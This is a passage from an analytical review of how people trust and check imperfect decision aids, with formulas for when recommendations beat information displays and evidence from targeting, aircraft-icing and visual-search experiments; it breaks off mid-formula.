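Recent work with conversational AI suggests that people trust a new aid from the start, rather than beginning cautiously and trusting it more as it succeeds. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions with two possible answers and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, which the experimenters had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, 80 percent of the students who disagreed with an accurate adviser in the first conversation switched to its answer, although it had no track record yet to justify their trust.

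Their third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to conditions. The adviser argued for the correct answer in four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt most sure of. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67 percent gave in to the previously accurate adviser and 21 percent to the inaccurate one. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make students more careful, as 38 percent gave in to the previously accurate adviser and 48 percent to the inaccurate one, which is not a significant difference.

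An adviser that can argue its case differs greatly from a screen that shows only "E2-A3", but Jones and colleagues also tested a one-line statement of the answer. Fewer people followed it, and the pattern was the same: 25 against 6 percent with feedback, and 19 against 16 percent without. Command posts may often resemble the condition without feedback. If a crew accepts the second-nearest artillery unit and the attack succeeds, the crew can't tell from the outcome that the recommendation was wrong.

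Even with feedback, people may not adjust their trust when an aid's reliability changes gradually. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. An aid advised them, and they saw the correct answer after every trial. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points every 50 trials, and for the other it fell in the same steps. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes.

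Operators have trouble judging an aid's reliability partly because of chance. In 50 trials, an 80 percent reliable aid makes about 10 errors and a 70 percent reliable one about 15, but chance alone typically moves either count by about three. Early experience can also mislead. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting its first five cases right, and one that is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of getting its first 20 right. If first impressions last, some operators will overestimate an aid because it made no errors when they began using it.

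Holland and Neyedli infer from people's accuracy that those who began with a reliable aid kept relying on it as it got worse. This is plausible, but they did not measure reliance directly, and with a colour ratio of 51 to 49, people had very little to go on except the aid. The flat trust ratings do not settle the question either, because trust and actual dependence on automation are often only weakly correlated, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. The capsule participants whose trust recovered while their checking stayed high are an example.

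*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which people underestimated an imperfect aid's reliability, perhaps because they expected perfection and gave each error too much weight. In one, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable, when it was 75 percent reliable for everyone. The groups told 60 and 75 percent underestimated it, and the group told 90 percent came closest to the true figure. An operator who underestimates an aid can still follow its wrong advice if checking is slow or done inattentively.

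In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues had people sort shapes with aids of different reliability, including one that was right 82 percent of the time and another that was right 50 percent of the time. Reliability affected performance less when the aids appeared in random order than when they appeared in separate sessions. Software whose reliability varies from one situation to the next could create the same problem, since the operator has to learn several reliabilities at once. The first experiment is limited as evidence about over-reliance because Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 participants for scoring below 50 percent on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. They took these scores as a sign of inattention, but relying too much on the aid would have produced the same scores.

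People learn better when each case includes a sign of how far to trust the advice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's confidence in each answer, which the experimenters made too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Participants improved over the trials in every condition. An operator who knows only that an aid is 80 percent reliable has no such signal, because the overall rate, even when it is exact, does not show which recommendations are wrong.

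### Why information helps, and when it stops helping

In the capsule experiment, six of 14 people followed a wrong diagnosis from an aid that only named the fault, about as many as with the more automated aids. Manzey and colleagues had expected errors to rise with the degree of automation. An aid that only names a fault belongs to the analysis stage, so the result seems to contradict the idea that information automation protects people from an aid's errors.

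This is probably because the diagnosis left people very little to decide. Once they knew the fault, they only had to pick the matching repair order from a menu. Similarly, labelling a track "threat" leaves little to decide when standing orders are to engage every threat. An unranked list of 18 distances does not suggest an answer. If so, people are safer when they have to compare the options themselves, and the stage at which the machine stops matters less. This inference rests on two very different experiments. Each capsule participant also saw only one wrong diagnosis, and there were only 14 people in each group, so a moderate difference between the aids could easily have gone undetected.

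Having to compare the options helps only if the displayed data is correct. In the capsule task, the gauges were always right and clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. When the artillery list contains a wrong distance, as with the misplaced A3, the participant has to check it by estimating the distances from the map, which takes about as much effort as doing the task without the aid.

This could explain why information automation lost much of its advantage over decision automation at 60 percent reliability in the 2007 experiment. Wrong data would mislead people in two cases out of five, however carefully they reasoned from it. People would also be more willing to ignore a recommender that failed that often, so its wrong advice would do less damage per trial.

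*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a similar dependence on good data in simulated air traffic control. Adding an aid with a lower degree of automation to one with a higher degree could help when the higher-degree aid failed and the lower-degree aid stayed reliable, but could do harm when both failed. A recommendation and a display that draw on the same faulty sensor will agree, and an operator who compares them may become more confident in the wrong answer.

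### Working memory and attention

To catch a wrong recommendation, a person has to keep a tentative answer in mind while comparing it with the aid's, so people with less working memory might be more likely to miss one. In *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin found that higher degrees of automation helped more when the aid was correct and hurt more when it was wrong, especially for people with lower working memory, who also tended to trust the aid more.

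That conflicts with Leidheiser's finding that working memory did not predict complacency in a targeting task. The results may differ because working-memory tests partly measure something else. Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022) argue in *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks* that the general ability to control attention predicts behaviour better than working memory capacity does. This would fit the capsule participants who opened the right gauges without registering the readings, although nobody tested their attention control. The evidence is too mixed to use either ability to select operators.

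### When checking less is sensible

Reduced checking is not always a mistake. Suppose an aid has reliability *r*, a check catches a share *d* of its errors, an uncaught error costs *L*, and each check costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In the capsule task, a wrong repair order meant at least another 60 seconds of manual control. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes ten seconds and catches nine errors in ten. With an 80 percent reliable aid, each check saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 60 = 10.8 seconds on average, so it is just worth making. At 95 percent it saves only 2.7 seconds, and a sensible operator who cared only about time would skip it. If the error could mean shooting down a friendly aircraft, the loss *L* is so large that checking would be worthwhile even at 99 percent.

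Judged by total errors, the capsule participants did well to use the aid. Those with the aid made about 0.4 errors each over the 19 faults, of which the aid misdiagnosed only the last. Those without it, who were 91 percent accurate on the first 18 faults, made about 1.7 errors each. Most of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis probably still made fewer errors in total than they would have made alone.

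They also checked somewhat less when checking was harder, completing 98 percent of the steps for the faults that were easiest to verify and 91 percent for the hardest. An older experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, is consistent with this. Its most automated aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it, so operators gained nothing by accepting its advice quickly. People with that aid spent more time checking than people with a less automated one.

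The effort of checking does not fully explain why operators fail to check an aid properly. Verifying the hardest faults took the same steps with all three aids, but people with the most automated aid skipped more of those steps, mostly the control actions, perhaps because their aid normally handled these for them. Saving effort is an even weaker explanation for opening a gauge without taking in the reading, which takes nearly as long as a real check and catches nothing. Some participants may have kept opening gauges only because the experimenters had told them to.

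The usual experiment cannot by itself separate sensible reliance from over-reliance. Researchers typically change how trustworthy a tool is and measure whether people's reliance changes too, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). People could adjust their reliance this way and still rely on the tool too much at every level of trustworthiness. There is also no agreed alternative for repeated use, according to reviews cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026).

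A better experiment would keep reliability fixed and vary how serious an error is and how long a check takes. Sensible operators should check more when errors are serious and less when checks are slow. The experimenters should also ask operators how often they think the aid is wrong. If the true error rate is 20 percent, someone who estimates 5 percent and skips checks has a false belief, while someone who estimates 20 percent and still skips them may have judged that checking isn't worth the time. They should also ask what people saw when they checked, as Manzey and colleagues did. In that study's second experiment, nearly half of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis would have appeared to check it properly if only their clicks had been counted.

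## Calculating which form of support gives better performance

A designer can weigh the benefit of correct advice against the harm of wrong advice by working out how many correct decisions each form of support would produce in total. If *r* is the aid's reliability, then

overall accuracy = *r* × accuracy on correct-advice trials + (1 − *r*) × accuracy on wrong-advice trials.

Take the earlier example of a recommendation that gains 5 points over information automation when it is right and loses 15 when it is wrong. The accuracies behind it might look like this. (The numbers are illustrative.)

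| Percentage of correct decisions | Information automation | Decision automation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-advice trials | 88 | 93 |
| Wrong-advice trials | 78 | 63 |

Call the gain *G* and the loss *L*. (*L* here is a loss of accuracy, not the cost of an error, as it was in the rule for when to check.) Compared with information automation, the recommendation changes overall accuracy by *r* × *G* − (1 − *r*) × *L*, so it wins when

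*r* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

With these numbers the break-even reliability is 15/20, or 75 percent.

| Reliability | Information automation, overall | Decision automation, overall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.0 | 81.0 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 86.0 | 87.0 | +1.0 |
| 95% | 87.5 | 91.5 | +4.0 |

The break-even reliability depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. At 60 percent reliability, decision automation gives better performance if the loss is less than 1.5 times the gain. This limit rises to 4 times the gain at 80 percent reliability and 19 times at 95 percent.

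The table also assumes that the two aids are equally reliable, but an unranked list may be right more often because ranking errors can't affect it. If the list were right 90 percent of the time and the recommendation 80 percent, the recommendation would lose its advantage, and both would give an overall accuracy of 87.0 percent.

### When some errors cost more

The calculation so far counts every wrong decision equally. The break-even point moves when the errors a recommendation causes are more serious than the errors it prevents. In the targeting task, for example, good advice might mostly keep people from choosing the second-nearest artillery unit or running out of time, while bad advice might lead them to attack the wrong target. Making all errors more serious by the same factor would not move the break-even point, because it would multiply *G* and *L* by that same factor.

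If an error of the second kind costs *k* times as much as one of the first, decision automation wins when *r* > *kL* / (*kL* + *G*). With the same illustrative gain and loss, the net benefit per 100 decisions, measured in ordinary errors avoided, would be:

| Relative cost *k* | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 | +4 | 75% |
| 5 | −27 | −11 | +1 | 94% |
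| 10 | −57 | −26 | −3 | 97% |

At 80 percent reliability, the recommendation's advantage is so small that errors only a third more harmful would cancel it. This is the strongest argument for keeping decision automation out of lethal decisions unless it is very reliable.

The consequences of errors can also favour the recommendation. In missile defence, hesitating over a real warhead may be worse than wasting an interceptor on debris. If the errors that the recommendation prevents are twice as serious as those it causes, *k* is 0.5 and the break-even falls to 60 percent. Someone who knows the job has to supply the value of *k*, because it can't be calculated from the accuracy data.

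### Why the gain and the loss move with reliability

Values of *G* and *L* measured with the current aid can't be used in the formula to predict performance with a better or worse one, because people use a good aid differently from a bad one.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier studies of alarm aids and found that operators were more likely to follow alerts without checking when a larger share of the alerts were correct. The same was true of how they relied on the aid's silences. They cross-checked more when the aid performed worse. Incorrect silences seemed to increase checking more than false alerts did, though the difference fell just short of significance.

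A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator checks at random on a share *v* of trials, and on those trials does the whole task alone with manual accuracy *m*. On the rest, the operator copies the aid. Then

overall accuracy = *v* × *m* + (1 − *v*) × *r*.

When the advice is right, the operator makes an error only if they check it and then get the task wrong, so accuracy is 1 − *v* × (1 − *m*). When the advice is wrong, the operator has to check it and get the task right, so accuracy is *v* × *m*.

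The next table uses a manual accuracy of 80 percent and invented checking rates that fall as the aid improves.

| Reliability | Share of trials checked | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 88.0 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| 80% | 30% | 94.0 | 24.0 | 80.0 |
| 95% | 10% | 98.0 | 8.0 | 93.5 |

As the aid becomes more reliable, overall accuracy rises but accuracy on wrong-advice trials falls sharply. A designer might measure accuracy on right-advice and wrong-advice trials at 60 percent reliability and assume that both would stay the same at 95 percent. That designer would predict 86 percent accuracy overall, which is too low, and 48 percent on wrong-advice trials, which is far too high. The second error is more dangerous if the wrong-advice trials involve friendly aircraft.

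In this model, using the aid and working alone give equal performance when the aid's reliability equals *m*, the operator's own accuracy. Copying the aid helps if it is more accurate than the operator and hurts if it is less accurate, and checking more often reduces either effect. At 80 percent reliability, the aid and the operator are equally accurate, so how often the operator checks does not change the total.

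Operators also care about more than accuracy on one task. In an experiment by Schuler, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats so they could attend more to a tracking task they were doing at the same time. A calculation that covers just threat detection would show only the loss in accuracy.

### The 2012 targeting data

The 2012 targeting study can be used to test the random-checking model. The group with high enzyme activity scored 82.5 percent alone and used an aid that was 80 percent reliable. If they had checked the aid at random, their overall accuracy would have been between 80 and 82.5 percent, whatever share of trials they checked, but they scored 87.6 percent with the aid.

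The model also fails to fit this group's accuracy when trials with correct and wrong advice are considered separately, because it assumes that people check both kinds at the same random rate. The group scored 90.6 percent with correct advice, which implies that they checked 54 percent of those trials, and 75.4 percent with wrong advice, which implies that they checked 91 percent.

One explanation is selective checking, in which people work out the answer for themselves more often when the advice is wrong. Participants rarely clicked the "Information" button when the advice was right, which supports this explanation. Selective checking can make a person more accurate than either the aid or the person working manually, because they put their effort into the cases where the aid fails. To do this, they need some sign, in each case, that the advice may be bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports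 a similar effect when the sign comes from the aid. All the AI advisers in that study were right 66 percent of the time, but people were more likely to beat both the adviser and their own first answers when the adviser's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

The other explanation is practice, because the manual trials came first. If the high-activity group's manual accuracy had risen from 82.5 to about 89 percent by the time they used the imperfect aid, checking a random 85 percent of trials would reproduce all three of their scores. The low-activity group would need a rise from 83.9 to about 90 percent and checking on 96 percent of trials. Both groups would need the same improvement, about 6.5 points, so practice is harder to dismiss.

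Given the pattern of clicks, improvement during the session can't fully explain the accuracy on wrong-advice trials. Selective checking can't fully explain it for the low-activity group either. They scored 86.5 percent on these trials, whereas checking all of them at their original manual accuracy would have given only 83.9 percent, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance. A second block of manual trials at the end of the session would have shown how much people had improved.

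The same data show the problem with assuming that gain and loss stay fixed as reliability changes. Compared with working alone, the high-activity group gained 8.1 points when the advice was correct and lost 7.1 when it was wrong, so the formula predicts that the aid will match the manual baseline when 47 percent of its advice is correct. But people are unlikely to treat an aid that is wrong more than half the time as they treated this one. With the always-correct aid, the group's gain over the manual baseline was 11.1 points rather than 8.1.

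### The best possible team in a two-choice task

To judge whether operators use an aid well, it helps to know the best that a person and an aid could do together. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate this for tasks with two possible answers, such as "hostile" or "friendly". In the theory, each aircraft produces some amount of evidence that it is hostile, and the observer answers "hostile" if that amount exceeds a cutoff. Hostile aircraft tend to produce more of this evidence than friendly ones, but the ranges overlap, so some errors are unavoidable.

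Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two ranges are:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means the observer is guessing. For an observer who favours neither answer, *d*′ is twice the *z* of their accuracy. It is therefore 1.87 for a person who is right 82.5 percent of the time, 1.68 for an 80 percent reliable aid and 0.51 for a 60 percent reliable one.

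If the person and the aid judge independently, and the aid reports how strong its evidence is, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

√(*d*′ human² + *d*′ aid²).

For the person who is 82.5 percent accurate and the aid that is 80 percent accurate, the result is √(1.87² + 1.68²), or about 2.5, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90 percent. With the 60 percent aid, the result is 1.94, or 83 percent, so even a person who used the weaker aid perfectly would gain almost nothing from it.

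Most recommendations give an answer without the strength of the evidence for it, which slightly lowers the best performance a person and an aid can reach together. Meyer and Kuchar, in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), calculated that a person and a yes-or-no aid, each with a *d*′ of 1, can reach about 1.3 together, compared with 1.4 from the square-root formula. They also found that working together helps most when the two are about equally good.

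*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2026), sets out the ideal way to use a yes-or-no aid. The operator should move the cutoff after each piece of advice, and move it further when the aid is more accurate. If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common and an aid that is right 80 percent of the time calls one hostile, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is. The operator should then overrule the aid only if their own evidence favours "friendly" by more than 4 to 1. The threshold is 1.5 to 1 for a 60 percent aid and 19 to 1 for a 95 percent aid.

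Applying this method to the person who is 82.5 percent accurate alone gives:

| Reliability of a yes-or-no aid | Ideal accuracy, correct advice | Ideal accuracy, wrong advice | Ideal overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88 | 76 | 83 |
| 80% | 95 | 58 | 88 |
| 95% | 99 | 26 | 96 |

The ideal user of an 80 percent reliable aid gets 58 percent right when the advice is wrong, about 25 percentage points less than when working alone. Researchers often treat such a drop as automation bias, and a larger drop with a more reliable aid as over-reliance. In a two-choice task, someone using the aid perfectly would show both. The sharper contrast that Rovira and her co-authors found at 80 percent therefore needn't mean that their participants trusted the better aid too much. To show over-reliance, researchers have to find that people's accuracy when the advice is wrong is lower than ideal use would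 produce, or that the errors are serious enough to justify more caution than the ideal user in this table shows.

These figures don't apply directly to the targeting task, which had 18 possible pairs, and it is a coincidence that 87.6 is close to 88. If two independent judges pick the same pair out of 18, they are very unlikely both to be wrong, so the best possible team could do better than it would with two options.

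Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, for example when the operator and the aid rely on the same radar. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between the two members' errors among the quantities that determine whether a team can beat its better member. When the evidence available to the two has a correlation ρ, the square of the best sensitivity becomes

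(*d*′ human² + *d*′ aid² − 2ρ × *d*′ human × *d*′ aid) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ at 0.5, the person at 82.5 percent and the 80 percent aid can reach only about 85 percent together, instead of 90.

### How close people come to it

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. Participants knew the aid was right 93 percent of the time, could look at each image for as long as they liked, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

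Across three experiments, participants were about 84 percent accurate without the aid and about 90 percent accurate with it. Copying the aid every time would have given 93 percent, and ideally combining their own judgments with the aid's would have given about 96. The third experiment added points for correct answers, but these made no clear difference.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine two judgments. The five most efficient models all predicted better performance than people achieved. In the model that best matched people's overall sensitivity, the operator defers to the aid at random, with a probability equal to the aid's reliability. This is the checking model above with *v* set to 1 − *r*. It is useful for predicting roughly how much an aid will help, but it didn't match how participants changed their answers after each kind of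 advice, so they were probably using a different strategy.

Two other accounts fitted the data about equally well. In one, everyone shifts the cutoff towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should. In the other, people settle disagreements with the aid at random, and some almost always defer while others almost never do. Only in the first account do people overrule the aid mainly when they feel sure of their own answer. Selective checking differs from random checking in the same way. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the first account because the second implies that people have no common tendency, which seems unlikely.

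In a later test, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, used aids that were 60, 85 or 96 percent reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance and the 60 percent aid did not, but people came closest to ideal use with the 60 percent aid. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explains that this happens because the ideal way to use a nearly useless aid is close to ignoring it. Compared with ideal use, someone who is 82.5 percent accurate alone loses less than one percentage point of accuracy by ignoring a 60 percent aid, but more than 13 by ignoring a 95 percent one.

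A poor aid may slow people down even if they ignore it. Zhang and colleagues found that people sorted shapes more slowly with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid.

*Leaving money on the table*, a later study of 127 people, found the same pattern. Aided performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid can help most.

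Differences between the tasks may explain why participants in these studies followed the aid too little, despite the evidence of over-reliance elsewhere. The dot-judging participants had one thing to do, no deadline and an exact figure for the aid's reliability, while people in the targeting task had ten seconds and had to guess how reliable the aid was. The same person can also rely on an aid both too much and too little. An operator who shifts only halfway towards the aid will still follow some of its wrong advice, but will reject a larger number of its correct answers.

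Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, got a more favourable result with images of baggage. People using a simple "Danger" or "Safe" alarm were more sensitive than the alarm alone by about 70 percent when it was 70 percent reliable, 41 percent when it was 80 percent reliable, and 11 percent when it was 90 percent reliable. A four-level alarm that also signalled doubt did significantly worse than the simple one at 90 percent reliability, but not significantly differently at 70 or 80 percent. However, only six people were tested at each level of reliability, and Zhou excluded one participant for scoring below the alarm. That exclusion biases the comparison, because scoring below the alarm was a possible result of the experiment.

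### The 70 percent crossover

The best-known break-even figure in this field comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who pooled 35 data points from 20 studies and concluded that aids less than about 70 percent reliable tend to be worse than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, though they count 16 studies rather than 20. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons between several levels of reliability got +2 or −2. The straight line they fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

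The figure comes from comparing an aid with no aid, so it doesn't show whether a recommendation works better than an information display. The aids were also diagnostic, meaning they reported on the state of the world (a target is present, two aircraft are on a collision course) rather than choosing among courses of action.

Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They measured the size of each effect in standard deviations instead of scoring its significance. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent reliability, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

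In an artificial visual search task, an aid that was 67 percent reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations. In a simulation of drone operation, aids that were 64 percent reliable lowered performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, there would be no basis for estimating the crossover, the reliability below which an aid harms performance. In both studies, the aid supported a secondary task that participants did alongside a more important one. A command post may resemble those conditions more than a single-task experiment, so the warning about unreliable aids deserves attention there, although the evidence for it is limited.

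There is also a theoretical reason to expect the threshold to vary between tasks and people. If people check the aid at random, the break-even point is their own manual accuracy, which could be 55 percent in one task and 90 percent in another. It can be lower if they check selectively, and higher if the aid distracts them.

Later experiments put the threshold below 70 percent. Xu, Ma and colleagues estimated in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks* that an aid for recognising types of vehicle would have no effect at about 55 percent reliability. In *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, alarm systems that were 69 to 94 percent reliable all helped people compared with having no alarm. With the least reliable one, though, people had to give more attention to the monitoring task and did relatively worse at another task they were doing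 at the same time.

Even deciding whether an aid passes a threshold can be difficult. Rein and colleagues found this with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability depends on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft count as cases where it was right not to warn. It scored above 72 percent, the top of their confidence interval, when they counted a large set of these pairs, and below 39 percent, the bottom of the interval, when they counted none.

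## Checking the result in air defence, flight and visual search

The targeting result could be specific to the artillery task. Three earlier experiments also compared information automation with decision automation, one in aircraft identification, one in flight in icing conditions and one in visual search. In the aircraft and icing experiments, a wrong recommendation did more damage than wrong information. The search experiment seems to show an even larger advantage for information, and at a lower reliability than either of the targeting aids, but its two kinds of cue were not equally informative.

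### Identifying aircraft

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An imperfect aid gave participants status information about each aircraft, a recommendation about its identity, or both. Those who received only status information had to work out the identity themselves. According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, imperfect advice harmed performance more when it came as a recommendation than when it came as status information.

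The effect is in the same direction as in the targeting result, and this task is also about air defence. But the later account gives no accuracies, sample size or level of reliability, so the gain and loss needed for the break-even formula can't be calculated from this experiment. It is best treated as evidence of an effect of unknown size.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argue that information automation is safer partly because it does not hide the raw data. They add that people given a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. If hidden data were the whole problem, adding status information to a recommendation, as in the condition with both kinds of support, should remove it. Their account covers the two forms only separately, so it doesn't settle the point. In the targeting experiment, however, wrong advice reduced accuracy even though the map stayed on the screen beside every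 recommendation, which suggests that hidden data is not the whole problem.

More recent work on choosing uninhabited vehicles for missions also suggests that the effects of information and recommendations are not simply additive. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, participants received no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, with and without recommendations. Neither the information nor the recommendations were always accurate. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate overall. Additional information also made decisions faster, but it significantly improved accuracy only with a recommendation, even though people seemed to examine the information more closely without one.

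This result means that a designer who removes a recommendation can't assume that extra information will make up for it. It doesn't contradict Crocoll and Coury, because overall accuracy can hide worse performance on trials where the advice was wrong, as the 2012 targeting data showed.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both forms of support with 27 commercial pilots doing a task close to their own job. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in a later pooled analysis used participants other than students, and this study was one of them. The pilots were randomly assigned to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, the second had a status display that showed where ice had formed, and the third had a command display that recommended what to do about it.

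The location matters because ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can call for opposite responses. Either surface can stall, meaning air stops flowing smoothly over it and it no longer produces the force the aircraft needs. Pilots generally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but they usually have to pull back on the controls and raise the flaps to recover from a tailplane stall. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the problem worse.

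Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), the team developing the icing system, report that each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe and controls. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had it on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aid's information was 70 percent reliable. Sarter and Schroeder also varied when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot, which can mask the effect of ice on the controls, was on.

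Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse with either display than pilots with no aid. The graph that Bragg and colleagues published shows how often pilots stalled, with the two displays combined:

| Condition | Stalls (%) |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.0 |
| Aid accurate | 18.1 |
| Aid inaccurate | 88.9 |

Accurate information prevented about 12 stalls per 100 approaches, and inaccurate information added about 59. If the aid was 70 percent reliable across the approaches counted in the graph, pilots with an aid stalled on about 39 percent of them (0.7 × 18.1 + 0.3 × 88.9), compared with 30 percent for pilots without one. To break even with the manual baseline, the aid would need to be about 83 percent reliable (59/(59 + 12)). That is well above the usual crossover of about 70 percent, so one serious kind of error can move the threshold considerably.

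These figures are rough because the graph shows no counts, and 88.9 percent is eight in nine, which could be 96 stalls in 108 approaches or 16 in 18. The figures also combine the two displays, so a separate break-even can't be calculated for each. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information harmed performance more with the command display than with the status display, and more when the kind of icing was unfamiliar. The command display's break-even would therefore be higher than the status display's, unless its accurate information helped enough more to offset the greater harm.

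This experiment has an advantage over the other two as a comparison of stages. If each location of ice has its own correct response, "ice on the tail" and the instruction to pull back rest on the same diagnosis and contain the same information. Pilots with the status display had to take one more step, from the diagnosis to the action. That step seems to have partly protected them against errors, but they still did worse than pilots without an aid.

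The protection was probably limited because a pilot who believes that the tailplane is iced and knows the procedure has little left to decide. The capsule participants were in a similar position when an aid identified the wrong fault and they only had to pick the matching repair. A status display that shows one cause is much closer to a recommendation than an unranked list of 18 distances is, although both are information automation.

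Pilots also had few good ways to check the display. In a survey of regional airline pilots by the same project, 93 percent of the 386 who replied said they mainly detected and diagnosed ice by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, especially at night. Some mentioned other signs, such as falling airspeed, a need for more power or unusual adjustments by the autopilot, but these show that something is wrong more clearly than they show where. (The project sent out 6,407 surveys, so the 386 replies may not represent regional pilots in general.)

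The experiment led to two slightly different pieces of advice. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display for an urgent problem, such as a stall, even though it will sometimes lead to the wrong action. They suggest a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or there is more time.

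A stall close to the ground is urgent, and a wrong response is very serious, so that second rule gives conflicting answers in the case that inspired it. Air defence has the same difficulty, since a crew may have seconds to decide and the aircraft may be friendly. Resolving the conflict requires an estimate of how often delay causes harm and how often a wrong command does. On these figures, an aid that is 70 percent reliable would need to prevent far more harm from delay to be worth using in either form.

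The experimenters chose the 70 percent figure, so it is not an estimate of how reliable a finished icing system would be. In simulation, the project's neural network did much better at its own task, estimating how severe the ice was. Even without one important set of measurements, it made a large error in only about one reading in a thousand. But ice formed on the wing and tail together in those simulations, so the network didn't have to tell wing icing from tail icing, as a pilot must. A designer would need to know how often it confuses the two before using the 83 percent threshold.

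### Cues in a visual search

Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) made the comparison with a simpler task and a wider range of reliability. Twenty-four people searched displays with automated cues that were 50, 70 or 90 percent reliable. One kind of cue indicated the target's location (information automation), and another recommended "fire" or "no fire" (decision automation). Participants also used both together.

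Location cues helped at all three levels of reliability. The "fire" and "no fire" cues had little effect. Performance with both kinds of cue combined suffered most when reliability was 50 percent.

The cues in this comparison differed in more than their stage. A location cue has many more possible outputs than a cue with two answers, and a percentage of correct outputs means little without the number of possible outputs. If stage were the only difference, the result would clearly favour information automation, even when the aid was wrong half the time. It would also conflict with the targeting experiment, where information automation lost much of its advantage when reliability fell to 60 percent.

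Suppose that "fire" and "no fire" are correct equally often. A coin toss would then be right half the time, and so would a 50 percent reliable cue. After seeing "fire", a participant knows exactly as much as before. (If the two answers are not equally common, a 50 percent cue can still be useful, just as the alarm that sounds too easily can be trusted when it is silent.)

Now take an invented display of 20 objects, one of which is the target. Pointing at random would be right 5 percent of the time, so a cue that points to the target half the time is ten times better than chance. A participant who inspects the objects one by one, with no cue, has to look at 10.5 on average. With a cue, the participant can start at the marked object. If the cue is right, the search ends after one look. If it is wrong, the participant has wasted one look and has 19 objects left, which brings the average to 11.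 The expected number of looks is therefore

*r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 11.

At 50 percent reliability that is 6 looks, a saving of more than 40 percent.

Information theory puts the two cues on one scale. It measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. For a cue with *N* equally likely answers, whose errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, the information is

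log₂*N* − *H*(*r*) − (1 − *r*) × log₂(*N* − 1),

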